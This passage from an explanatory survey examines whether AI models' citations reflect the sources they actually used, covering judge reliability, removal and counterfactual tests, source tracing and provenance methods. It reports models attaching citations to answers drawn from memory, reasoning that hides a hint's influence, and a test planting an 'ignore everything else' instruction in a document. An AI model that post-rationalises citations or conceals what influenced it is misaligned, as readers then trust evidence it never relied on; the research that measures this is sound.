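Nearly all these figures depend on a model that decides whether a passage supports a statement. ALCE uses a model with 11 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned on pairs of texts labelled for entailment. Later studies mostly give a general language model the passage, the statement and a set of instructions. Researchers then compare its verdicts with people's, often using Cohen's kappa:

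κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. ALCE's judge reached 0.70 for recall but 0.53 for precision, partly because it couldn't detect partial support. Newer judges do better on some tasks. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of search-based models, kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims and the quotations behind them, it was 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with another, close to the 0.85 between the two annotators.

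When judges and people disagree, the judge is often stricter. In *Verifiable by Construction*, both annotators accepted all 30 quotations the judge had called fully supportive, and also found full support in four or five of the 30 it had called partially supportive. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that an annotator considered supported, mostly borderline overstatements. But Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be lenient.

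Strictness makes a large difference to the result. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, had five judges score the same answers. The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the judge. On 208 scientific claims that people had labelled, three of the judges performed as follows:

| Judge | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it caught |
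|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

These three judges mostly agreed on which citations were fine, but when one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. High overall agreement can hide this because most citations are good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are bad, and a judge catches 40 of them while wrongly flagging 4% of the good ones, or 38. The judge is right about 95% of the time, yet nearly half of its 78 flags are wrong. A developer who trained a model with a penalty for each flag would penalize good citations almost as often as bad ones.

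Goo and colleagues propose choosing the cut-off from human labels instead of trusting the judge's own. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations, and the judge has scored each on how well supported it looks. The developer sets the cut-off at the 90th lowest score and flags every citation that scores at or below it. If a new unsupported citation resembles those 99, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among them, so the rule catches it at least 90% of the time.

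The guarantee depends on how closely the examples used to set the cut-off resemble the mistakes the judge will face. Goo and colleagues set the cut-off using mismatched passages from the same paper, which are easy to spot, and it caught only 37% of harder cases in which the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. Developers who want a reliable judge therefore need people to label realistic mistakes, including the overstated claims in ForceBench.

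### What a perfect score leaves unknown

Suppose a model writes "The bridge closed because of a cracked beam" and cites the press release and both newspaper stories. Each page entails the sentence on its own, so recall and precision are both 1, even if the judge makes no mistakes. But all three pages repeat one inspector's account, and none comes from the county. Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise redundant citations because readers may appreciate several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice, but counting one origin three times could also do the most harm for such claims.

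The model would get the same score if it had written the sentence from memory and then searched for pages that agreed with it, which researchers call post-rationalisation. Removing a page to see whether the answer changes may not show whether the model used that page. Yuan and colleagues tested four models and found that 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when they hid the listed location of a fact, but were no longer correct when they hid every copy. Hiding every copy shows that the answer depended on the fact, but not which copy the model had read.

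## Did the model rely on the sources it names?

A page can support a model's answer without having influenced it. To check whether the model relied on the page, researchers have to change what the model reads and see whether its answer changes. The results depend a good deal on what they change.

### What makes a citation faithful?

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The document must be one the system retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement.

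Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and another mentions only that Berlin has the best night-life. A model that answers "Berlin" could arrive at a citation in three ways:

- It reads the answer in the first document and cites that document. This citation is faithful.
- It already knows the answer, sees that the first document agrees and cites it. This citation is correct but post-rationalised.
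- It already knows the answer and cites the second document because the word "Berlin" appears there. This citation is post-rationalised and wrong.

The first two produce identical text, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the answer.

This definition requires more than causal dependence, so a citation to a page that the model misread isn't faithful. If a system writes an answer first and then searches for something to cite, its citations aren't faithful either, even if they are all correct, because the pages didn't affect the answer.

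### Planting words in the wrong passage

A faithful citation should still point to the same passage after someone adds irrelevant text to another. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered each question using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked the question again. They added only the phrase, with no facts around it, so the model had no good reason to cite that passage.

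When the phrase was in a random passage, the model cited that passage for it 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for relevant passages the model had not cited before, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These rates leave out the 30% to 37% of cases where the phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, though the passage about Ledger was still available. When they planted words in relevant but uncited passages, 9% to 15% of citations moved on three sets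 of Wikipedia questions, and 3% moved on a set based on other web pages.

They also ran a control that Wallat and colleagues had not, counting how often the model cites the same passage without the planted words. In one version of the test, they planted words in passages that the model already cited for a different sentence, and counted any citation of those passages. The rate was 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them, because they had chosen passages the model already cited. The high rate is therefore not evidence of post-rationalisation. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the rate was 11% to 20%.

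The two studies used different models and counting rules, so it isn't clear why their rates differ so much. Both show that models place citations partly by matching words, but neither shows that the answers came from memory. The model could have read Ledger's name in the right passage both times and attached the wrong citation. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that, once the words are in the cartoon passage, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

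### Taking a source away

A removal test looks at the answer instead of the citation. Suppose a model writes "The crack is four millimetres wide", and the inspection report is the only page in its context that gives the width. The model assigns this sentence a probability of 0.90 with the report and 0.03 without it. The drop in log-probability is

log(0.90) − log(0.03) ≈ 3.4,

which means that the report made the sentence 30 times likelier. This is good evidence that the model relied on it.

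Now suppose the press release, which repeats the width, is in the context as well:

| Pages in the context | Probability of the sentence | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection report and press release | 0.90 | |
| Press release only | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Inspection report only | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Neither | 0.03 | 3.40 |

Removing either page alone changes almost nothing, because the model can get the width from the other. Someone who removed pages one at a time would conclude that the model had used neither. This is a serious weakness of the method when tracing dependency chains, since relays repeat their origins and search results often contain several copies of the same claim.

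ContextCite, the method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many sources at once. It works in four steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and remove a random half or so of them.
2. Record the probability that the model would still write the original statement, and convert it to log-odds.
3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Fit a simple model in which each source adds a fixed amount to the log-odds:

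log-odds of the statement ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where *v* is 1 if a source is present and 0 if it is missing, *b* is a constant, and the weight *w* is the source's score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one of their examples, this allowed Cohen-Wang and colleagues to score 98 sentences with only 32 removals.

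ContextCite tested its method on cases where the cause of the response was fairly clear. It hid instructions in a document, such as an order to ignore everything else, and looked at responses in which the model had obeyed them. The method ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Random removals also handle two copies better than removing pages one by one, because about a quarter of the selections leave out both. If nothing pushes the weights towards zero, fitting the simple model to the four rows of the table gives the inspection report a weight of about 2.9 and the press release about 2.8, so both pages now appear to matter. But the weights wrongly imply that removing the report alone would lower the log-odds by 2.9, when it lowers them by only 0.2. They also don't show which page the model read. And if six pages gave the width, only one random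 selection in 64, on average, would leave out all six. With 32 selections, there is about a 60% chance that this never happens, in which case the scores would probably show little reliance on any page.

A removal test can also show almost no effect because the model had already learned the answer in training. For example, a model might give "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with a document about Germany's capital and 0.98 without it. The small drop means that the model didn't need the document, but it may still have taken the answer from the document when it was there.

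### Changing a fact

Researchers can test whether a model is using the retrieved passages or its memory by making the two disagree. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a date or other number that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that repeats the false value is using the passages, and one that gives the original value is using its memory.

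For example, after they changed the date of the first iPhone, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple had released it on "June 29, 1967". The date is absurd, but the citation was faithful. When they changed the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still wrote 1977 but cited three of the passages.

Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as they did to answers from the passages.

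The rate depends on how far Abbas and colleagues moved the date:

| Change to the date | From memory, Qwen2.5-7B | From memory, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is right to reject a nineteenth-century iPhone, so the top row is probably the best guide to ordinary use. Even there, the test measures whether a model resists a false page, and a model that does might still rely on a true one.

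Small leaks of the correct answer can also affect the measured rate. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the correct year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". After they fixed this and dropped questions that gave the value away, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

They also used their altered passages to test how often other methods rank a random answer from memory as more suspicious than a random answer from the passages, where 50% is chance. Removing passages one at a time scored 54% to 67%, depending on the model. ContextCite scored 51% on Qwen2.5-7B, the only model they ran it on. ContextCite measures how much a passage raises the probability of a statement, which a passage can do whether or not the model would have remembered the fact, so the low score doesn't mean that ContextCite is broken.

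The best methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value itself with and without the passages, and scored about 79% on average. But they mostly detect whether a model can give the correct value without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do this for 220 of the claims, and it still followed the altered passages for 191 of those.

Programs that check entailment scored close to chance. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, but in their test the altered passages contradicted every answer from memory. The checkers should have detected those contradictions, and they failed partly because they were small and weak.

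### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that decide whether to add a citation. They ran the same question with two documents. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", one document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the other gave an unrelated fact in a sentence of the same form. They then copied the model's internal activity at one point in the first run into the second, or the reverse, and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation.

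One strong early signal came from the word "Uganda" in the question, which the model had matched to the same word in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive signals. When van Dort and Heuss boosted by 20% the parts of the model that favour citing, it added over 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers barely changed. So answering and citing seem to be partly separate, which would explain how a citation can move to a cartoon while the answer stays the same. However, this experiment used one small model and very simple questions. The two documents also differed in both country and city, so the comparison can't separate matching the country from finding the answer.

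### Influence and disclosure

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out something that influenced the answer. To find out whether a source had an influence, researchers compare answers with and without it. They then read what the model wrote to see whether it mentioned the source.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers measured whether models relied on a hint and whether they said so. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without the hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the method is still useful.

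Runs without a hint are essential for estimating how often the hint changed the answer. Suppose a model picks option C in 30% of runs without a hint, and in 60% of runs with a hint that points to C. If the hint never pushes the model away from C, half of the C answers in the hinted runs would have been C anyway. A model that mentions the hint in half of its C answers in the hinted runs might therefore be disclosing every case in which the hint mattered, or none of them.

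Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured influence much more precisely, but did not measure how often models disclose it. They added a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)" to multiple-choice questions, or credited the hint to a friend or a dog. They ran three small reasoning models 200 to 500 times on each question, with and without the hint. The effect was roughly

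log-odds with the hint = log-odds without it + strength of the source + susceptibility of the question.

A total shift of 1 would raise an option's probability from 20% to 40%, or from 50% to 73%. Professors had more influence than friends, who had about as much as dogs.

On a question with four options, a hint should have no effect if its source is right 25% of the time, which is chance. If the source is right less often, the hint should make its option less likely. Two of the models, Qwen and Gemma, still moved towards the hinted option when the prompt stated that the source was right 25% of the time or never right.

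Some of the reasoning did disclose the hint. In one run, Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." This disclosure gives readers a useful reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't make the dog's influence any more reasonable. A model could also write that it is ignoring a hint and still shift towards it, which only a comparison of many runs would reveal.

When a model searches the web, the system logs the pages it opens, so developers don't have to rely on the model's own account. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, used such logs to study questions whose answers had changed after the models' training. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over the job in March. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them, and confirmed the claim, citing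 an outdated article on PayPal's website.

Luna opened no page in 54% of the cases where it searched. In those cases it relied at most on snippets, the short extracts in search results, so its citations named pages it had not read in full. In a controlled comparison of Luna and six open-weight set-ups with the same search results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Models may have opened pages on easier questions, but another experiment suggests that reading helps. When Walters and colleagues put the relevant page in the prompt, the number of outdated sports claims that Gemma 4 31B accepted fell from 14 out of 50 to none. For Qwen3-8B, it fell only from 16 out of 49 to 8.

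A log can show that a model had access to a page, but not that it used the page. Walters and colleagues examined what happened inside three models when a prompt named a footballer's old club but also included a current page with the new one. In the cases Qwen3-8B got wrong, the new club ranked above the old one partway through the model's later layers, but the old club overtook it just before the answer. So the page had influenced the model, but a reader would see no sign of it. These errors didn't come purely from memory, since the prompt also named the old club.

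Walters and colleagues also report rates of "unfaithful" citations, but they mean citations to pages that contradict the answer. Their rates measure a failure of support, so they can't be compared with those of Wallat and colleagues or Abbas and colleagues.

### What the model learned in training

If a model answers from memory, the source is somewhere in its training data. The equivalent of a removal test would be to retrain the model without a particular document, which takes far too much compute to do for each answer. Researchers have tried several methods that need less compute, but these methods establish different things.

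The simplest method is to search the training data for the model's own words. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace in 2025 to do this for its OLMo models, whose training data are public. OLMoTrace finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the longer and more distinctive ones, and shows the documents that contain them. If a model writes "a crack four millimetres wide in the north beam" and OLMoTrace finds those words in the blog post, the model almost certainly trained on text with that wording. The match doesn't show that the model learned the fact from the post, because it might have learned the fact from the inspection report, in different words. If the model rephrases a claim, the search may find no match. OLMoTrace's developers warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the answer or as support for it.

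Developers can also teach a model to label its sources. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each training dataset a tag and trains the model on every example twice, once normally and once with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Later, a developer can add the marker to any question, and the model will end its answer with a tag. With five datasets, the tag was right about 96% of the time.

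However, the datasets covered topics as different as fictional authors, medicine and dangerous knowledge, so a model could often guess the right tag from the topic. A small classifier that had no part in writing the answers did slightly better, at about 98%. Mo and colleagues made the task harder by tagging each of 199 fictional authors separately and, in another test, by completely rewording the questions. The tags remained accurate, which shows that the model associates facts with tags and not just with phrasing.

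But an association with a dataset doesn't prove that the answer came from it. Mo and colleagues tested questions that needed facts from two sources. They sampled ten answers and counted a success if both correct tags appeared among them. The success rate was over 99%, although only 21% to 30% of the answers were correct. The tags evidently show which sources a question is about, even when the model hasn't learned the answer from them. The method also works only for developers who control the training, and Mo and colleagues warn that someone could train a model to give false tags.

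Researchers can know the true source of an answer in advance by training a model on invented facts. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist and trained nine models further on them. A model that then correctly answers a question about one of these things must have learned the answer from the new articles or guessed. They also wrote decoys that kept an article's topic and style but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer.

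The task was to rank all the articles by how likely they were to be the source. Li and colleagues trained a ranking program for this. With plain questions, it put a correct article in its top ten 77% of the time, compared with 56% for the best ordinary text search. Both did worse when the questions were disguised or indirect, and their averages across all conditions were 52% and 37%.

The program looks for articles that support an answer, so a high rank doesn't prove that an article caused the answer, as Li and colleagues point out. They also counted any paraphrase of the right article as correct, because the models had trained on the paraphrases too, so the test doesn't show whether the program can distinguish an original source from one that repeats it. Real facts are even harder to trace, since a model may have trained on millions of documents stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany,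 and it may not have learned this from any single one.

### Does reliance matter to the reader?

A reader who only wants to know whether a claim has support might not care how the model arrived at it. The inspection report that describes a crack is equally good evidence whether the model read it first or remembered the crack and then looked up the report. People often cite this way too. A lawyer who remembers a rule and then finds the case that established it has not misled anyone. How the model arrived at a claim also doesn't affect the links between documents.

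This is a good argument for a single link, provided the reader opens the page and understands it. It is weaker for the answer as a whole, because a model that starts with an answer may look only for pages that agree. Suppose it can find an agreeing page 95% of the time when a claim is true, and 80% of the time when the claim is a popular myth. By the earlier formula for updating odds, finding one multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.2, which raises an even chance to 54%. The page itself may contain stronger evidence, but the reader still won't know what the model passed over.

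Whether the model relied on the inspection report also affects how much evidence there is. If it took its answer from the report, its agreement with the report adds no evidence. If it remembered the answer, the memory might come from the engineer's measurement, which would be separate evidence, or from an earlier copy of the same report. If the inspector corrects the report, a model that relies on it will change its answer, but a model that relies on memory may repeat its old answer, as Luna did about PayPal.

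Reliance matters most to the many readers who never open a source, because they take a citation as a sign that the model looked something up. A post-rationalised citation misleads them. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out. For the bridge, it could write, "I remember this from training, and the inspection report agrees." Developers can't yet enforce this by automatically flagging citations that hide an answer from memory. When Abbas and colleagues tried this with their best signal, no more than 45% of the flags were right on any model.

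## Can models trace a claim to its origin and state the inferences on the way?

A correct citation shows only that the cited page supports the model's sentence. To trace the claim further, a model has to find each page's own source, judge whether each writer repeated the claim accurately, and state any inference that the writers made without stating it. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately. Models do best at finding a relevant document and worst at recognising what somebody inferred from it.

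### Finding the links

Yi Zhang, Zachary Ives and Dan Roth turned claim provenance into a language-processing task in *Who Said It, and Why?* (2020). They defined a provenance graph, which records where a claim may have come from and how it changed. To build one, their program extracted who said what from each text and used an entailment model to connect those statements to the claim. This can work where hyperlinks are missing, as in a newspaper sentence like "the council reported that an inspector had found a crack", which names two sources without linking to either.

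Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, set a narrower but more exact task. For each sentence of a text, a model has to pick out the sentences it came from in a set of supplied documents and label each relation:

- **Quotation:** the sentence copies all or part of the source sentence.
- **Compression:** it paraphrases or summarises the source.
- **Inference:** it follows from the source, which doesn't state it.
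- **Other:** anything else, such as a contradiction.

If the inspector wrote "I found a crack four millimetres wide in the north beam", then "a beam has cracked" is a compression and "the bridge needs repair" is an inference.

The dataset has 5,199 sentences in English and Chinese. Search programs shortlisted possible source sentences, GPT-4o labelled them, and eight graduate students spent about 510 hours correcting the labels. The students agreed fairly well on which sentences were sources (a kappa of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the language and number of documents) but less well on the relation (0.49 to 0.62).

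The best of 11 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 51 out of 100 when it chose from a shortlist and 10 when it had to search the full text. The 51 is an average of about 64 for finding the right sentences and about 39 for also naming the right relation. GPT-4o, working from a shortlist, labelled 311 of 672 inferences as compressions and got only 299 right. These models are now old. The test probably favours GPT-4o and shortlists, since both helped produce the answer key.

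TROVE always supplies the right document among several, whereas *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had models search for it. *CiteGuard* removed one citation from an excerpt of a scientific paper and asked the model to name the paper it cited. The model could search Semantic Scholar, a database of scholarly papers, by title and abstract, search inside papers, or ask for the sentences around the excerpt.

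On 130 excerpts from computer science, DeepSeek-R1 correctly named the cited paper 68.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for people and 45.1% for GPT-4o. Kimi-K2 scored 60% on these excerpts but 28% on a small set from biomedicine.

But the paper an author cited isn't necessarily the origin of the claim. A model that perfectly predicted the citations in the irrigation papers would often send readers to documents that don't contain the 40% figure. CiteGuard can sort search results by citation count, which might make this worse, because heavily cited papers are often reviews. Choi and colleagues also asked annotators to approve alternatives that supported the claim at least as well as the original citation. A similar test could count only papers that contain the data.

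### When nobody cites anything

The newspapers in the bridge example might not mention the press release. Dates can still rule out some links, since a release from Tuesday can't rest on a story from Wednesday. But publishers revise pages after posting them, and a date doesn't show which of several earlier pages a writer used. Quotations narrow the choice further. If both newspapers print the same unusual remark by a council spokesperson, they probably took it from the same place, though the spokesperson may have repeated it to each reporter.

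A program can also compare the texts themselves. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, measure how much easier a text becomes to predict once a language model has read a possible source. For a text *P* and a candidate source *S*, the gain is

log p(*P* | *S*) − log p(*P*),

which they divide by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) they score. It is the removal test from the previous section, applied to a text that anyone might have written. In one experiment, they replaced parts of the true source with unrelated passages. The gain for reused content fell as they removed more of the source, while the gain for new content stayed near zero throughout.

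This method reached an F1 score of 0.94 (F1 combines precision and recall) on 6,791 pairs of scientific documents. In some pairs, one document reused material from the other. Counting shared strings of characters reached 0.90, but wrongly flagged 39% of the unrelated pairs, compared with 20% for the new method.

Similarity alone is a misleading sign of copying when two writers cover the same event. Guo and colleagues tested 1,600 pairs of news articles, each pair about one event. A standard keyword-based score flagged 71% of the pairs as reuse, and the average gain flagged 63%. A classifier based on how the gain was spread across the text flagged only two pairs. But nobody had checked whether the articles were independent, and newspapers often share agency copy. Some of the 71% may therefore have been correctly flagged, and the classifier may have missed real copying.

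Even a large gain doesn't show who drew on whom. Suppose a model gives these invented log-probabilities to newspaper story A, which is 100 tokens long:

| What the model reads first | Log-probability of story A | Gain per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −300 | |
| Press release | −180 | 1.20 |
| Newspaper story B | −190 | 1.10 |
| Press release and story B | −178 | 1.22 |

Story B looks like a good candidate, although the writer of story A never saw it, because both stories resemble the press release and therefore each other. In the last row, story B adds almost nothing once the model has read the press release, which suggests that the release is the common source. If the writer of A had copied from B, B's own wording should still have made A easier to predict. Guo and colleagues did not test this comparison, since they scored one candidate at a time, and it works only if the press release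 is among the candidates. They warn that a gain doesn't prove that one text came from another, because a shared topic, terminology or style can also make a text easier to predict.

### Walking back through a system's own notes

Some links are on record. When several agents write a report together, the system can log every note and summary along with the texts each agent read to write it. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, use such a log to trace each claim in the final answer back to the original documents:

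1. Split the answer into separate claims, and check each claim as follows.
2. Take the texts that the model read to write the answer, and number their sentences. A language model picks the numbers of the sentences that bear on the claim.
3. The language model judges whether this evidence fully supports the claim, doesn't fully support it or is inconclusive.
4. If the claim is fully supported or the evidence is inconclusive, go back to the inputs of the texts that supplied the evidence. If the claim is not fully supported, go back to the inputs of every text just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
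5. Repeat until the walk reaches the original documents, or until the verdict has been "not fully supported" a set number of times in a row.

The program discards any sentence number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent evidence. To locate an error, VeriTrail finds the last texts that fully supported the claim before the verdict changed. Suppose a system writes that the crack in the bridge is four centimetres wide:

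| Text checked | Width it gives | Is "four centimetres" supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of all the notes | four centimetres | yes |
| Notes on the inspection report | four millimetres | no |
| Inspection report | four millimetres | no |

The claim appears in the summary but not in the summary's inputs, so an agent introduced the error when writing the summary. If no text had supported the claim, VeriTrail would have attributed the error to the final answer.

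Microsoft's *VeriTrail*, a post about the same method, describes a real case of that kind. A system had written that problems with repairing electric-car batteries "contribute to" weak car sales in China. One of its inputs had only the weaker claim that such problems "may also contribute" to weak sales, and another mentioned China's electric-car market separately. In a second case, VeriTrail traced a claim about efforts to lower the cost of diabetes supplies in the United States through four rounds. It ended at a quotation about a proposed cap on insulin prices in North Carolina, so a reader could see how little evidence supported the general claim.

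Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. The news system was far more complex than the bridge example, with over 114,000 pieces of text in an average log. The table compares two settings with the strongest alternative, which searched the original documents for similar passages and asked the same model, GPT-4o, for a verdict.

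| Method | Unsupported claims caught (books) | Flags that were right (books) | Unsupported claims caught (news) | Flags that were right (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one failure | 87% | 44% | 90% | 55% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three failures | 71% | 76% | 56% | 85% |
| Search and verdict | 70% | 40% | 58% | 66% |

A user who wants to miss as few unsupported claims as possible would stop after one failure and accept many false alarms. These figures measure how well VeriTrail detects unsupported claims, but not how often it correctly identifies the step that introduced the error, because people had labelled only the final claims. VeriTrail also traces claims only as far back as the supplied documents, which it assumes are true. If a system had read only the blog post, VeriTrail would trace the claim no further than that post.

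### Following citations upstream

Nobody logs what a scientist reads before writing a paper, but the reference list is a partial record. In *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) follow chains of references to decide whether a citation misrepresents its source. Their program starts with the citing sentence and the cited paper, then collects the papers in the cited paper's reference list. At each step, it keeps the ten papers closest in meaning to the claim. A language model checks whether each citing text faithfully represents the paper it cites and carries its reasoning into the next check. It then scores how serious the misrepresentation is.

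They report the AUC, which is the probability that the program scores a random miscitation as worse than a random valid citation, so 0.5 is chance. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Steps followed | Citations that people had checked | Computer science citations with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.836 | 0.721 |
| 2 | 0.854 | 0.768 |
| 3 | 0.847 | 0.745 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.731 |

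Looking one step past the cited paper seems to help a little, and going further seems to hurt, perhaps because papers further back in the citation chain have less to do with the claim. But the first test set has only 50 citations, too few to draw firm conclusions from such small differences. The planted errors in the second set are citations to collaborators, to the same journal or to unrelated fields. A citation to a collaborator may be accurate, so this set partly tests whether a program can spot odd citations rather than false ones.

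Following chains with a language model is slow, so Wu and colleagues trained a small graph neural network, which passes information along the citations, to imitate the language model's reasoning. The combined system reached 0.96 and 0.81 on the two sets and ran about a hundred times faster than the language model following chains. In both sets, though, the right answer concerns only the first citation. The results suggest that reading further up the chain helps a model judge one citation, but not that it can trace a claim to its origin.

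### Naming what went wrong

A model that finds a faulty link between a claim and its source should also report what is wrong with it, because different faults need different fixes. A claim that is too broad needs to be narrowed to what the source supports, while a claim that is only partly supported needs another source. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,453 citations, each paired with the relevant passage from the cited paper. The models had to label each citation as correct or choose one of nine types of error.

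Merged into a simple choice between correct and incorrect, the models' answers were very good, with F1 scores between 92 and 97 out of 100 when they reasoned before answering. On the full set of ten labels, the best score was 60, from Qwen 3.5, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 59. These are averages across labels, so rare errors count as much as common ones. The table gives F1 scores for seven of the nine types on a scale from 0 to 1, with examples adapted to the bridge:

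| Type of error | Example | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Citing a maintenance schedule that doesn't mention a crack | 0.92–0.99 |
| Wrong number | "Six millimetres" for "four millimetres" | 0.73–0.87 |
| Wrong name or detail | "The south beam" for "the north beam" | 0.39–0.55 |
| Odd substitute for a standard term | "A cracked ray" for "a cracked beam" | 0.26–0.82 |
| Too general | "The town's bridges are cracked" | 0.28–0.53 |
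| Too specific | "Closed to lorries" for "closed to traffic" | 0.17–0.52 |
| Partial evidence | "A beam cracked and will be replaced", from a page that mentions only the crack | 0.19–0.43 |

Liu and colleagues noticed that the models, in their reasoning, often corrected a wrong name or an odd term before judging the citation. This helps in conversation, but a model that corrects a faulty link between a claim and its origin as it reads will report that the chain is intact. The opioid letter belongs with the claims that are too general, one of the hardest types.

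The annotators made most of the errors by altering correct citations, and nearly half of the incorrect citations have no evidence at all, which is easy to spot. The models' high scores on the simple choice may therefore not carry over to published papers. Even two annotators didn't always agree on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.76 on one small sample and 0.63 on another.

### Writing out the missing step

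Sometimes every document is accurate and the gap lies in the reasoning. An entailment tree makes that reasoning explicit. The statement to explain is at the top, and each statement must follow from those directly beneath it. For the bridge, a tree with three premises looks like this:

```
the bridge closed because of the crack
├── the bridge closed while a beam was cracked
│   ├── a beam was cracked                 (inspection report)
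│   └── the bridge closed                  (inspection report)
└── the county acted because of the
    beam's condition                       (no source)
```

The first two premises give the intermediate conclusion. The third is needed to reach the top claim, because without it the flood warning remains possible. All six pages leave out this premise, so a search for supporting passages won't find it, and the model has to work out that the argument needs it.

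EntailmentBank, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was the first dataset of such trees to include multiple steps. Its 1,840 trees explain answers to school science questions. A program scores a model's tree by comparing it with a reference tree in three ways: whether it uses the right premises, whether each step joins the right statements, and whether its intermediate conclusions mean the same as the reference's. Suppose a model leaves out the premise about the county and joins the other two directly to the top. It has used two of the three premises and no wrong ones, so its F1 score for premises is 0.8. But the tree as a whole is wrong, and the premise missing here is the one a reader most needs to see.

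When the early models received only the sentences they needed, about 35% of the trees they produced were perfect. Those models are long out of date, but better models don't fix a weakness in the scoring. A conclusion often has more than one valid explanation, so a program that compares a tree with a single reference will mark some good trees as wrong.

### Training a model to label its links

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to report its links while it writes. After each sentence, the model lists one or more triples, each made up of a document, a sentence in that document and a relation. The relations are TROVE's quotation, compression and inference. For "An inspector and an engineer both found a crack", the triples might be:

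```
(inspection report,       sentence 3, compression)
(engineer's measurement,  sentence 2, compression)
```

The training data came from long answers to questions from a public dataset, and GPT-4o labeled each sentence. Annotators removed or corrected badly formed examples, and three experts then checked that the cited sentences supported the answer and that the relations were right. This left about 22,600 examples.

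Training had two stages. Wei and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 12,540 of the examples, mainly to teach it the format. They then used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training shifts it towards those that score better than the rest of the group. The reward is

α × content score + β × provenance score,

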